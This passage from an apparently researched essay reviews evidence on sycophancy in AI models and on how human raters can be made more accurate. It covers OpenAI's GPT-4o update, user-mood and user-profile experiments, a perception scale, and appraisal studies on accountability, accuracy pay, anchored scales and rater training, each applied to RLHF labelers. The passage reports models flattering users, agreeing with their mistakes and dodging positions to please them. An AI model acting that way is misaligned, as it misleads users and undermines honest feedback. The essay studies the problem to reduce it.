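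OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining sycophancy, and that users' clicks probably added to the problem because they can favour agreeable replies.

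The new signal could have increased flattery directly, if users gave more thumbs-up to flattering responses, or indirectly, by reducing the weight of another signal that penalised flattery. The indirect effect could have occurred even if the new signal neither rewarded nor penalised flattery, so the update's failure does not prove that users' clicks favoured it.

OpenAI presents all this as an early assessment. It doesn't report a training run that repeated the update without the thumbs data, which would have isolated the effect of that signal. It also doesn't report how often users gave a thumbs-up to sycophantic replies. The account makes reward inflation from user feedback plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from feedback rather than the rest of the update.

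The testing before release is better evidence that users' approval can be misleading. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and their feedback and usage suggested they liked it. The company's standard tests also looked good, but none of its tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

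The experts had also talked to the model themselves, so it may have flattered them too, and the gap between targets and observers may not explain their doubts. Unlike ordinary users, they knew the company's guidelines for the model and had the job of looking for faults. Their doubts suggest that training and a clear task can help raters notice a problem even when they are the targets.

OpenAI also suspected that memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from earlier conversations, makes sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested a similar idea by placing a one-paragraph description of a fictional user before that user's message. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7.0 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect, so the models seem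 to have adjusted their answers to the user. The experiment involved no training, so a deployed model can become more sycophantic without new feedback from raters.

### Comparing a model's judgment with what it tells the user

Preference data can show what labelers reward, but measuring how much a model ingratiates itself requires a separate test. One way is to compare a model's opinion of some behaviour with what it tells the person responsible. Li and colleagues did this with the Reddit posts described earlier, and found that many critical verdicts disappeared when a model answered the user directly. To make the independent verdicts stable, they asked for each verdict with five differently worded prompts and took the majority answer. GPT-4.1 classified the replies, and its labels agreed well with those of three human annotators (kappa above .75).

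They repeated the comparison with 400 posts from a forum for unpopular opinions. Models rarely went from disagreeing with an opinion to endorsing it, and more often came to find some merit in it. Llama 3.3 changed 46.8% of its disagreements to partial agreement and 39.5% of its partial agreements to full agreement. For GPT-4o, the figures were 13.2% and 9.6%.

Only the independent prompt in these comparisons asked for an evaluation. A second experiment by Li and colleagues avoids that weakness because every reply went to a user and only the user's mood varied. They added a line to the system prompt, the model's background instructions, saying that the user had recently felt lonely, distressed, joyful or one of four other ways. On the posts about personal conflicts, the share of critical verdicts that disappeared rose by an average of 12.9 percentage points when the user was described as lonely,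 10.3 when distressed and 7.8 when joyful.

The researchers counted changes in the verdict, not the tone, so the results don't simply reflect models speaking more gently to a lonely person, which would be reasonable. Sympathy cannot fully explain the results, because joy had a substantial effect too. Perhaps any personal detail makes a model less critical. Adding a neutral fact about the user would show how much of the effect comes from emotion.

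The effect of the user's mood also depended on how the model learned of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed little when the mood was given in the system prompt, but when users said in their own message that they were distressed, the share of its critical verdicts that disappeared rose by 16.0 points.

On the opinion posts, when users were in a negative mood, models mostly avoided taking a position. When GPT-4o was told that the user had been angry, the share of its disagreements that changed to no stance rose by 63.2 percentage points. Li and colleagues call this evasive sycophancy and note that Jones's theory of ingratiation does not clearly predict it. A simple penalty for endorsing false beliefs would miss this behavior, because the model endorses nothing.

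A model can have good reason to change its answer when a user disagrees, since the user's opinion can be evidence. *BASIL* separates this from sycophancy by adding a third condition, in which someone other than the user holds the opinion. Suppose a model puts the chance that a negotiation will succeed at 60%. It raises this to 68% when an unnamed person predicts success, and to 75% when the user does. The first eight points could be a reasonable response to another opinion, so only the last seven, which depend on the opinion being the user's, count as sycophancy.

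These methods compare a model's answers with each other, so they work on moral and personal questions that have no agreed answer. But a model that praises everyone equally, including third parties, would pass the tests because its answers would not depend on who was asking.

### What onlookers dislike in a sycophantic chatbot

Another approach is to ask people how sycophantic a chatbot seems. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed a questionnaire for this purpose in three studies with 877 participants. Everyone read a conversation between a chatbot and another person, then rated the chatbot. The researchers began with 30 statements and kept the eight that worked best. These fell into three groups:

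- Uncritical agreement, such as supporting the user's viewpoint and not questioning their assumptions.
- Obsequiousness, such as excessive flattery and eagerness to please.
- Excitement, which means enthusiasm about the conversation.

In the second and third studies, the chatbot had instructions either to agree with and flatter the user or to challenge them. Readers could easily tell the two versions apart. In the second study, the sycophantic version averaged 4.09 on the five-point scale and the challenging version averaged 2.70. The difference was very large for agreement (d = 2.17) and obsequiousness (d = 1.85), but moderate for excitement (d = 0.46).

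Readers disliked some of the three more than others. The table shows how each part of the scale correlated with readers' other impressions, listing the second study before the third.

| Impression of the chatbot | Uncritical agreement | Obsequiousness | Excitement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | −.01, .02 | −.26, −.34 | .24, .25 |
| Quality of its information | −.08, .00 | −.27, −.33 | .26, .26 |
| Willingness to use it | .01, .07 | −.18, −.23 | .29, .32 |
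| Empathy | .34, .34 | .09, −.06 | .45, .45 |

Readers trusted chatbots less when they seemed obsequious and more when they seemed excited. Uncritical agreement was barely related to trust, but readers saw agreeable chatbots as more empathetic. The correlations do not show which impression came first, and someone who already distrusts a chatbot may call its compliments excessive.

Rehani and colleagues also had three AI models apply the scale to 838 conversations, and all three separated the sycophantic chatbot from the challenging one more sharply than people had. The researchers take this as evidence that AI raters can replace human ones, but people rated the chatbots only 0.4 points apart on excitement, while GPT-4 rated them 2.2 points apart. The AI raters may have answered every question based on a general impression of sycophancy. They can probably detect a very sycophantic chatbot,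 but they may not be able to tell which of its habits people would mind.

The readers were all observers, so their ratings can be compared with those of the users in Naveed and Fain's experiments. Users trusted the more critical, objective assistant less than the ordinary one, while readers trusted agreeing and challenging chatbots about equally. The gap between targets and observers could explain this pattern, although the two projects used different chatbots and conversations. Rehani and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be harder to notice when you are its target, and call for research comparing the two perspectives.

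If labelers who judge strangers' conversations react as the readers did, they would tend to mark down obvious flattery. But they might let unwarranted agreement pass, because it did not lower the readers' trust in a chatbot.

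## Trials of making raters accountable

One long-standing proposal for improving appraisals is to make raters answer for the scores they give. Researchers call this rater accountability, but they use the term for four different arrangements.

| Arrangement | In an appraisal | Whom the rater answers to |
|---|---|---|
| Being identifiable | The supervisor's name appears on the rating | Anyone who sees it, often including the employee |
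| Justifying the rating | The supervisor has to give reasons for the score | Whoever reads or hears the reasons |
| Review by a superior | The supervisor's boss checks the score and can object | The boss |
| Pay for accuracy | The supervisor earns more when the score is close to some measure of true performance | Whoever chooses the measure |

These arrangements can push a score in opposite directions. A supervisor who has to explain a 2 to the employee has a reason to raise it to a 3, but one who has to explain the 3 to an auditor with the sales figures has a reason to leave it at 2.

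### Why managers rate generously

Most of a manager's reasons for leniency, such as keeping relations pleasant and making the team look good, concern what happens after the appraisal. McNeal (2019), in *The Effects of Rater Performance and Perspective on Rating Leniency*, notes that managers may also inflate scores because they expect other managers to do so, and an honest score would then put their own staff at a disadvantage.

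Ratings rise when more depends on them. McNeal cites Jawahar and Williams's 1997 meta-analysis of 22 studies, which found that ratings used for purposes such as pay and promotion were a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings used for development or research. On a five-point scale with a standard deviation of 0.8, that is about 0.27 of a point, roughly twice the 0.14-point gain that Higgins's figures imply for a strongly ingratiating employee.

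Raters seem to be more lenient when they have to answer to the employee. McNeal describes a 2005 study in which raters gave higher scores when they knew they would have to deliver the feedback face to face. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) found a similar pattern at an online retailer, where ratings were higher on average when two employees rated each other than when only one rated the other.

A 2016 study by Bernardin and colleagues, which McNeal also reviews, is harder to interpret. Agreeable people gave more lenient ratings when they were not accountable, but agreeableness made no difference when raters had to put their names to the scores and discuss them with the employee. Accountability may have restrained the agreeable raters, or expecting the conversation may have made everyone else lenient too.

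### Giving reasons to someone with an opinion

Mero and Motowidlo (1995), in *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance Ratings*, had 247 undergraduates watch videotaped scenes of four simulated subordinates over two weeks and then rate them. The researchers set each subordinate's true performance by varying the proportion of good and bad scenes, so they could check the ratings against a known score. Students who had to justify their ratings in writing to the experimenter rated more accurately.

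In another condition, students learned that their subordinates' previous ratings had been too low. Those who had to justify their scores gave more favourable ratings than those who did not. Both groups had the same information, so accountability must have changed how they used it. The accountable students may have tried to please the experimenter or taken the information more seriously.

Several experiments at Virginia Tech examined how raters respond to an audience. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer's performance. Some expected feedback on their justifications, and some expected a reward for matching the true scores. Half of the women heard that a supervisor had rated the interviewer badly. Accountable raters who knew the supervisor's opinion gave lower ratings, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. Accountable raters who had not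 heard it were expected to be better at distinguishing the interviewer's strengths from her weaknesses, but they were not.

An earlier opinion can be evidence, so following it is not always appeasement. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) also raised doubts about earlier research in which accountable people had moved towards their audience's opinion. Students in the experiment expected to justify their ratings to one of their own professors, and the doubts came from the results of a group included to control for shifts towards a known view. The students seemed to worry mainly about giving someone a bad rating.

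Making raters accountable to someone besides the employee can counteract pressure from the employee. In *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy* (1998), everyone who rated a videotaped lecture expected to meet the lecturer afterwards. Some also expected a faculty representative to review their ratings, and others expected to explain their ratings to that representative in person. Stronger accountability to the representative brought the overall level of the ratings closer to the correct one.

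What the audience wants probably matters too. In *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, Doyle had 150 people rate videos of four trainers. Some rated anonymously, and others were held accountable in a way that encouraged either appeasement or accuracy. The anonymous and accuracy groups differed significantly on only one of four measures, differential elevation, which is how well a rater separates better performers from worse ones overall. Doyle interprets this difference as evidence that accountability improved accuracy. Differential elevation is especially relevant to ingratiation, which can change how employees rank.

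Accountability also seems able to prevent both underrating and overrating. Ikramullah, Khalil and colleagues (2022), in *Obliterating rating distortions*, compared 110 students' ratings of a good and a poor performer with benchmark ratings by ten senior managers. Students who were held accountable neither underrated the good performer nor overrated the poor one.

*The effect of rater accountability on performance ratings* (Harari and Rudolph, 2017) is a meta-analysis of this research. Tenbrink and Speer (2023) write in *Accountability during Performance Appraisals* that earlier research had identified the audience as an important moderator of accountability's effects. They therefore developed a questionnaire for managers that measures the pressure from different audiences.

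### Paying supervisors for accuracy

Kusterer and Sliwka (2022), in *Social Preferences and Rating Biases in Subjective Performance Evaluations*, tested paying raters for accuracy in an online experiment. They had 780 workers type text from 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Another person, acting as supervisor, saw each worker's results for one or four of the pages and rated the worker by estimating the percentage correct over all ten. In some groups the worker received a bonus of 2 cents for each percentage point of the rating, and in some the supervisor earned more for an accurate rating. Workers averaged 42–43% correct in every group.

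| Worker's bonus depended on rating | Supervisor paid for accuracy | Pages seen | Average rating | Points above true average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1 | 43.2% | 0.7 |
| No | Yes | 1 | 42.6% | 0.2 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 51.5% | 8.7 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 46.7% | 4.2 |
| Yes | No | 4 | 50.4% | 7.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 | 45.6% | 3.3 |

Supervisors hardly inflated their ratings when no bonus was at stake. When the rating determined a bonus, they became generous, even though they were anonymous and would never work with the person they rated. Concern for a stranger's pay was apparently enough to make them lenient. The researchers paid the bonus, so generous ratings also cost the supervisors no money.

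Paying for accuracy roughly halved the inflation. After Kusterer and Sliwka adjusted for the page each supervisor saw, the bonus's effect on ratings fell by about two-thirds, though this estimate is imprecise. The result is more impressive because the penalty for inaccuracy was small. A supervisor started with $4 and lost $0.0004 times the squared error, so an error of 10 points cost only 4 cents. Adding 8.7 points to an honest best estimate would have cost the supervisor about 3 cents on average and given the worker an extra 17 cents.

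Showing supervisors four pages instead of one gave them more information about a worker's performance. This reduced their average squared error by about as much as accuracy pay did, but it barely reduced their leniency.

Kusterer and Sliwka explain leniency with a model in which a supervisor weighs the employee's interests against accuracy. In words, the best rating for the supervisor to give is

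rating = best estimate of performance + (concern for the employee × value of a point to the employee) / weight on accuracy.

Raters give higher ratings when a bonus makes each point more valuable to the employee. Paying raters for accuracy makes them give accuracy more weight, so they add fewer points out of generosity.

The model also predicts that people who care more about others will rate more leniently, but the results only partly support this. Without bonuses or accuracy pay, supervisors who had shared money more generously in a separate task gave ratings 8.7 points higher than the others. This gap largely disappeared when the ratings determined bonuses. The generous supervisors also spent 28% longer on the rating and tended to make smaller errors.

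### Flattery was missing from the experiments

None of these experiments tested ingratiation. The people being rated appeared on videotape or typed text for a stranger, so they had no chance to compliment the rater. *The effects of the leader–member exchange relationship on rater accountability* (2017) discusses how raters and employees each try to influence the people above them during appraisals, but it is a conceptual paper without data.

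Kusterer and Sliwka's formula suggests that paying supervisors for accuracy would reduce the favoritism flattery creates, but would not correct the mistaken beliefs it creates. Suppose flattery makes a supervisor care twice as much about one employee as about the others, so he adds eight points to her rating and four to everyone else's. Doubling the weight on accuracy would cut these additions to four and two, halving her advantage. But flattery may instead raise his estimate of her performance, for example by convincing him that she has good judgment because she agrees with him. He would then believe the inflated rating, so paying him for accuracy would give him no reason to lower it.

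Written reasons might help with the second problem, because a supervisor who has to cite evidence may notice that he has little. But he could also write a more polished defence of a score he has already chosen. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* cites research suggesting that people who are held accountable may rationalise earlier decisions, so asking for the evidence before the score would be safer.

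When a supervisor's boss reviews his ratings, a supervisor who changes a rating to match the boss's known opinion may be engaging in opinion conformity, one of Jones's forms of ingratiation. The employee's flattery would then influence the score less, but only because the supervisor was trying to please his boss.

### Whom labelers answer to

Labelers lack most of a manager's reasons for leniency. They don't have to give the model bad news, work with it the next day or worry about its pay, and it doesn't rate them in return. In this respect they resemble the supervisors in Kusterer and Sliwka's groups without bonuses, who were barely lenient. But a labeler can like the more agreeable reply without caring about the model.

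Labelers have to satisfy whoever checks their work. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how developers can validate labels by measuring how well labelers agree with each other or with "gold labels" that the developers supply. It also asks whether a labeler who gives too many unexpected answers should lose the job. Both checks have been in use for years. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that OpenAI selected labelers for GPT-3 who agreed with each other 76% of the time, while another group of researchers relied on labelers who agreed closely with experts.

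Labelers who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to guess what the auditors would choose. This could improve the labels if the auditors clearly penalise flattery. But if the auditors also like agreement, or the labelers think they do, the audits will reinforce the labelers' bias toward it.

One precaution is to hide the auditor's view from raters. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) did this in a study where experts had to classify statements that AI models had labelled differently, and give a written rationale for each label. The researchers chose each case because at least one model had given it a particular label, but hid that label from the experts to avoid biasing them. An AI model then used the experts' answers to revise the labelling guide. The study did not involve preferences between replies or test whether writing a rationale reduced bias.

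Some indirect evidence suggests that giving reasons improves ratings. In *Accountability in peer assessment*, Patchan, Schunn and Clark (2017) studied 287 students who reviewed each other's work. Part of each student's grade depended on how consistent their ratings were with those of other reviewers, how helpful their comments were, or both. Students who thought only their comments counted gave more criticism and suggested more solutions. They also rated more consistently than those who thought only consistency counted. Trying to write useful comments may have made them read more closely.

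But only 30% of the students correctly understood which rule applied to them, so the researchers grouped them by the rule they believed applied. This undid the random assignment. More conscientious students may have been more likely to think that their comments mattered.

Labelers should probably write their own rationales if the rationales are to help. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales written by language models changed people's ratings of how plausible an answer was. A labeler who asks a chatbot to explain why one reply is better might therefore adopt the chatbot's preference.

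### Checking labelers against known answers

Developers can also mix questions with known answers into a labeler's work and pay a bonus for correct answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that such questions need a clear answer and should look like the rest of the work. If labelers can recognize these questions, they may take care only when answering them.

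Researchers compared two kinds of check with 90 online labelers. One kind contained an instruction such as "Please select the first option". The other was an ordinary pair of replies in which one was clearly better. For each kind, the researchers compared how accurately labelers who passed every check and those who failed at least one answered the remaining questions. The gap was larger for the ordinary-looking checks, so these were better at identifying careful labelers. Because labelers could earn a bonus with either kind, the experiment does not show whether the bonus improved their work.

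The way Liu, Cai and colleagues choose the questions could reward labelers for favouring flattery. They select the pairs of replies that an existing reward model is most certain about. For the most certain tenth of pairs, the model's choice matched the human label more than 90% of the time in most of the six datasets they examined. But if both the model and the original labelers favoured agreeable replies, some of the "correct" answers will too, and new labelers will earn bonuses for sharing the bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts screen the selected questions. The experts could remove such cases and add pairs in which the more flattering reply is plainly wrong.

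A bonus with a fixed pass mark also limits labelers' effort. As the number of checks grows, a careful labeler becomes almost certain to pass, so she can reduce her effort until she is only just above the mark. In the theoretical model, the company's loss from being unable to observe effort shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks. Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 1,000 would cut the loss by a factor of only about four.

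Pay that rises steadily with the labeler's score works better in theory because, with no pass mark, a labeler always gains something by being more careful. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *How Humans Help LLMs* that the loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so ten times as many checks would cut it to a tenth.

### Paying labelers when no one knows the correct answer

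Many comparisons have no agreed answer, which makes an expert's opinion a poor test of a labeler's effort. In the muscle example, labelers chose the agreeable reply 55% of the time. If a careful labeler and an expert each have a 55% chance of choosing that reply, they will agree on 0.55² + 0.45² = 50.5% of such pairs, while a labeler who guesses at random will agree with the expert on 50%. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that for three of four real datasets, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 comparisons per labeler to judge effort reasonably well, even under optimistic assumptions. They point out that a company able to afford this could have the experts do the labeling.

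Their alternative is to show a labeler some of the same comparisons twice and pay for consistency. Suppose a labeler repeats her earlier choice 95% of the time when she is careful and 50% of the time when she guesses. If she is careful on 80% of comparisons and guesses on the rest, she will be consistent on 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86% of the repeated ones. The company can detect the drop from 95% without deciding which replies are better.

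This test measures effort but not bias, since a labeler who always picks the more flattering reply will be perfectly consistent. Rewarding effort could even strengthen a shared preference for flattery. If labelers choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time when they are careful and 50% when they guess, labelers who are careful on 80% of comparisons and guess on the rest will choose it 54% of the time. Persuading them to be careful every time would raise the figure to 55%, unless closer reading also helped them see through the flattery.

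The assumption that careless answers are random may also be wrong. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two datasets of human feedback and found that the inconsistency in them leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts, although the new verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

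Peer prediction pays labelers according to how their answers relate to those of others. Paying for simple agreement would not work, because everyone could choose the first reply every time and collect the full amount. One solution is to subtract the agreement that would occur anyway:

score = agreement on the same comparison − agreement between answers to different comparisons.

Suppose two labelers judge which reply is more accurate, each is right 80% of the time, and the better reply is equally likely to come first or second. They will agree on 68% of shared comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), and their answers to unrelated comparisons will match 50% of the time. Each labeler's score is the difference, 0.18. If both always choose the first reply, their answers match 100% of the time in both cases, so they score zero. Random guessing also scores zero.

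Such rules usually ensure only that honesty gives the highest average score when others are honest too. That may not be enough if the company pays a bonus above a certain score, because a labeler would then care about the chance of reaching it. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and Xu, 2025) presents a rule for questions with two possible answers, such as which of two replies is better. With this rule, honesty gives the labeler at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy, so it is the best choice for any payment that rises with the score.

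*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to language models instead of labelers. It scores a model's answer by how much the answer helps another model predict others' answers, and reports that the method resists deception.

Among labelers, however, peer prediction could reward flattery. If everyone else judges accuracy, and flattery is unrelated to accuracy, a labeler who always picks the more flattering reply will match the others only by chance and score zero. But if all labelers can easily tell which reply is more flattering and always pick it, they will agree on every shared comparison and on half of the unrelated ones. Each will then score 0.50, nearly three times the honest pair's score. A developer could make this strategy less profitable by adding known-answer questions in which the flattering reply is wrong.

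## Trials of anchored scales and rater training

Accountability can make raters want to score accurately, but they also need to know what performance merits a 3 or a 4. If an appraisal form lists only "customer service" and the numbers 1 to 5, supervisors have to decide what good service is, and they may see it more readily in employees they like. Psychologists have tried to address this by printing examples of behaviour on the form and by training raters to apply the same standard.

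### Building an anchored scale

A behaviourally anchored rating scale marks its points, from worst to best, with examples of what an employee might do. Smith and Kendall introduced the method in 1963. It usually involves five steps.

1. People who know the job describe incidents in which someone did it very well or very badly.
2. The developers of the scale sort the incidents into dimensions of the job, such as "helping customers" and "keeping records".
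3. A second group of people who know the job sort the same incidents again, without seeing where the developers put them. The developers discard any incident that the second group often puts somewhere else.
4. Judges score how good or bad each remaining incident is, and the developers discard those on which the judges disagree widely.
5. The developers place each surviving incident on the scale at its average score.

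Suppose a chain of shoe shops is writing a seven-point scale, and someone describes an assistant who phoned three other branches to find a customer's size. If 17 of 20 supervisors put this under "helping customers" and give it an average of 6.1, it becomes the example near the 6. Frequently praising the manager's window displays wouldn't clearly fit any dimension, so it would probably be dropped at the third step. The re-sorting can therefore keep flattery off the form, as long as "getting on with management" isn't one of the dimensions.

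This process is slow. According to the National Research Council's *Pay for Performance* (1991), researchers who used the first step to describe military officers' work collected more than 3,000 incidents. Finished scales usually have five to nine points, although having more than five does not make ratings more reliable.

### Comparisons with simpler scales

Anchored scales did modestly better than other formats in some early comparisons. In *Behavior-Based Versus Trait-Oriented Performance Ratings* (1975), 23 US Navy officers rated their subordinates on an anchored scale, a scale with the same dimensions and definitions but no examples, and a scale of personal traits. The anchored scale did somewhat better than both on three of four measures. The National Research Council describes a 1973 study of 537 department store managers, in which an anchored scale produced less lenient ratings than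 a checklist of how often each behaviour occurred. It also produced less halo, the tendency to give someone similar scores on everything. But the raters had helped to write the scale, which may have made them use it more carefully.

Anchored scales did worse when they came from a different workplace. In *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed*, raters agreed with each other slightly more and felt slightly more confident with a borrowed anchored scale than with a plain numerical one, but they were also significantly more lenient and distinguished less well between employees. The raters had not helped develop the scale, and some of its examples may not have suited their setting.

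Researchers gradually lost interest in redesigning scales. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* cites several papers that found little benefit from it, including one by Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis from 1975. In 1980 Landy and Farr published a review of appraisal research which, as Landy later recalled, drew on hundreds of articles from the previous 30 years. They proposed a moratorium on studies of scale design, and few appeared afterwards.

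In *Evidence for the Effectiveness of an Alternative Multisource Performance Rating Methodology*, Hoffman, Gorman and colleagues (2012) argue that this verdict rested on the wrong measure. Most older studies counted signs of bad rating, such as high averages and halo, instead of checking the ratings against known performance. Suppose three employees deserve 4, 4 and 5. One supervisor gives them 2, 3 and 4, and another gives them 4, 4 and 5. The first looks stricter, but all of the first supervisor's scores are wrong. Hoffman and colleagues cite several studies that used better measures, including accuracy, and found that redesigned scales helped.

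The older comparisons had other weaknesses. According to the National Research Council, some used the anchored-scale procedure to choose the dimensions for both scales, so they tested only differences in how the form presented those dimensions. *Behavioral expectation scales versus nonanchored and trait rating systems* adds that many comparisons had students rate their teachers, and only a few sound ones had managers rate subordinates.

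The National Research Council concluded from several reviews that a scale's format makes very little difference as long as its dimensions and anchors are clearly defined. Adding examples to a carefully defined labeling scale may therefore achieve little, but the conclusion doesn't cover a labeling form with one undefined item for "overall quality".

Anchored scales have a better reputation in job interviews than in performance appraisals. Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales*, report that the scales are associated with more reliable ratings, better predictions and less bias in interviews. Like interviewers, labelers judge a short sample of behaviour and can score it at once.

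### Relative scales and resistance to flattery

*Rating accuracy, leniency, and rater perceptions when using the RPM and BARS* (Feeney, Daljeet and colleagues, 2024) compares an anchored scale with the relative percentile method, in which the supervisor scores each employee from 0 to 100 relative to others doing similar work, with 50 as average. The study treats accuracy, leniency and raters' opinions as separate outcomes because a scale can reduce leniency without improving accuracy, and raters can dislike a scale that works well.

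Scoring people against each other discourages general leniency, because a supervisor who gives everyone 80 claims that his whole team is far above average. But he can still give a favourite 70 when her work deserves 60.

A labeler who chooses between two replies is also making a relative rating, which cannot record that both replies are bad. If both confirm a user's mistake, she has to choose on other grounds, such as tone, and training then rewards the wrong answer she picked. On an anchored scale for correcting mistakes, both would get the lowest score. Such pairs may be common, since in most of the comparisons Meta's researchers audited, either both replies agreed inappropriately or neither did.

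None of these comparisons was designed to test whether a scale makes ratings harder to influence by flattery, and there are reasons to expect anchored scales to give only partial protection. The National Research Council cites research suggesting that supervisors remember an employee mainly through general impressions, such as "mature" or "hard-working", and reconstruct her behaviour from these when they fill in the form. If an employee has charmed her supervisor into thinking she is reliable, he may sincerely recall that she answered complaints promptly. A supervisor who wants to do her a favour can inflate her rating even more easily, because the form shows him which example earns the top score.

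Psychologists have tried to prevent deliberate favours by hiding the score from the rater. On a mixed standard scale, the supervisor reads a shuffled list of good, average and poor examples and marks whether the employee is better than, equal to or worse than each. On a forced-choice scale, the supervisor picks which of several equally attractive descriptions best fits the employee. Someone else then calculates the rating. A developer could similarly have labelers answer factual questions about a reply, such as whether it repeats the user's mistake, and calculate the reward from their answers. But a supervisor or labeler can still guess which answers look favourable, and the reviews found that format generally had little effect.

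### When examples distort a rating

Examples can also mislead raters who are trying to be accurate. In *Behavioral Anchors as a Source of Bias in Rating*, 180 people rated videotaped lectures using scales that included examples of good or bad teaching. The examples had occurred on the tapes but were not typical of the lecturer. Ratings moved towards the kind of example on the form. A lecturer who was usually clear but had once lost his place could get a lower score if the form mentioned losing one's place.

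Half the participants read the scale before the lectures and half read it afterwards. The bias was similar in both groups, so the examples probably affected what people remembered rather than what they noticed while watching. This should be less of a problem for a labeler who has a short reply in front of her. It could still matter in a long conversation, where one polite correction near the start might make her overlook ten later answers that agreed with the user.

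According to the National Research Council, raters also sometimes attend only to the behaviour that a scale's examples depict and ignore the rest. Hoffman and colleagues note that raters can mistake an example for the only behaviour that earns a score, when it is meant to illustrate a level of performance. They cite a suggestion that this confusion makes raters like the scales less.

Hoffman's team printed a definition of each dimension on the form, with a few examples labelled only as effective or ineffective, to avoid tying each example to one number. Raters then scored several specific behaviours under each dimension. The team took the idea from a method of training raters.

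### Training raters to use the same standard

In frame-of-reference training, raters first learn what each dimension means and see examples of good and poor performance on it. They then score practice cases, often on videotape, and compare their scores with those of experts. The trainer explains the differences, and the raters try again with new cases. Bernardin and Buckley proposed the method in 1981 as an alternative to warning raters about common errors.

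Such warnings can backfire, because supervisors told not to give many high scores may mark down a team that is actually good. The National Research Council makes the same point about telling raters to avoid similar scores across dimensions, since some people do perform well on several. Frame-of-reference training is instead meant to move each score closer to the experts' score, whether up or down.

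Woehr and Huffcutt's 1994 meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*, distinguished four kinds of training: frame-of-reference training, warnings about errors, training in what the dimensions mean, and training in how to observe behaviour. It treated halo, leniency, rating accuracy and observation accuracy as separate outcomes, which avoided the older assumption that less lenient ratings must be more accurate.

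*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated the review with more than four times as many studies and confirmed that frame-of-reference training makes ratings more accurate. The gains varied by type of accuracy. One of the largest was in differential accuracy, which is how closely ratings on each dimension follow the real differences between the people rated. This is encouraging because liking, unlike general leniency, changes who is rated higher. Raters also became more accurate about which behaviours had occurred.

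Practice seems to be an important part of the method. *Rater training*, which examined the components of the training, found that making repeated practice ratings improved accuracy. Its control group was a more demanding comparison than the weak controls in earlier research, which had made it easy for training to look effective. The training should also match the rating form. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* found that raters agreed more when their training suited the kind of scale they were using.

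Rating forms with printed definitions and examples may provide some of the benefit of rater training. In a laboratory experiment by Hoffman and colleagues, people who used such a form rated more accurately than a control group, and about as accurately as people who had received frame-of-reference training. For a developer with thousands of labelers, changing the form would be much cheaper than running workshops.

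### Little evidence from real appraisals

Most of this evidence comes from laboratories because researchers need a true score to measure accuracy against. They can get one by filming an actor performing a job at a chosen level and having experts rate the film, but nobody has a true score for a manager's year of work. Raters of a film also have no history with the person in it and nothing to gain from a generous score.

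Hoffman and colleagues tested their form on real managers enrolled in a business course. Supervisors and subordinates rated 131 managers on an ordinary form in 2004 and 2005, and 190 others on the new form between 2006 and 2008. The researchers had no true scores to compare the ratings with, so they looked at patterns in the ratings instead. On the new form, raters distinguished more clearly between dimensions such as problem solving and stress tolerance, and their ratings contained less random error.

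That pattern is what we would expect if the examples reduced the influence of liking, because liking someone tends to raise all her scores together. But the evidence is indirect, since the researchers compared different managers in different years and had also changed other parts of the form. A fall in random error also doesn't show that flattery matters less, because raters can share a bias.

A randomised trial with surgeons was less encouraging. In Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity*, 47 surgeons were assigned to frame-of-reference training or no training, then scored trainees on suturing and knot-tying. Training had no significant effect on any of the four assessment tools. With about 23 surgeons in each group, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. Experienced surgeons may also have already agreed on what a good knot looks like, leaving little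 room for training to improve their ratings.

The National Research Council adds that it is unclear how long the effects of training last. It also cites Murphy and Cleveland's 1991 argument that training helps most when raters lack knowledge, and that it will not make overall ratings more accurate. Training may therefore do little against favouritism, since a supervisor who gives an employee a 4 to please her may already know that she deserves a 3. Most of the US Navy raters interviewed said that they considered the consequences of a high or low score before filling in the form.

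Labelers may be better candidates for training, because they have fewer reasons to inflate a score knowingly. If a labeler prefers a flattering reply because she hasn't noticed that it is wrong, or because she thinks the developer wants friendliness, a trainer can correct her. But training teaches raters to reproduce experts' scores, so experts who like flattery will pass that preference on.

### A scale for correcting a user's error

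An anchored scale on a labeling form could separate a reply's substance from its charm. The illustrative scale below measures how well a reply corrects a user's error, using the earlier example of a user who thinks muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising.

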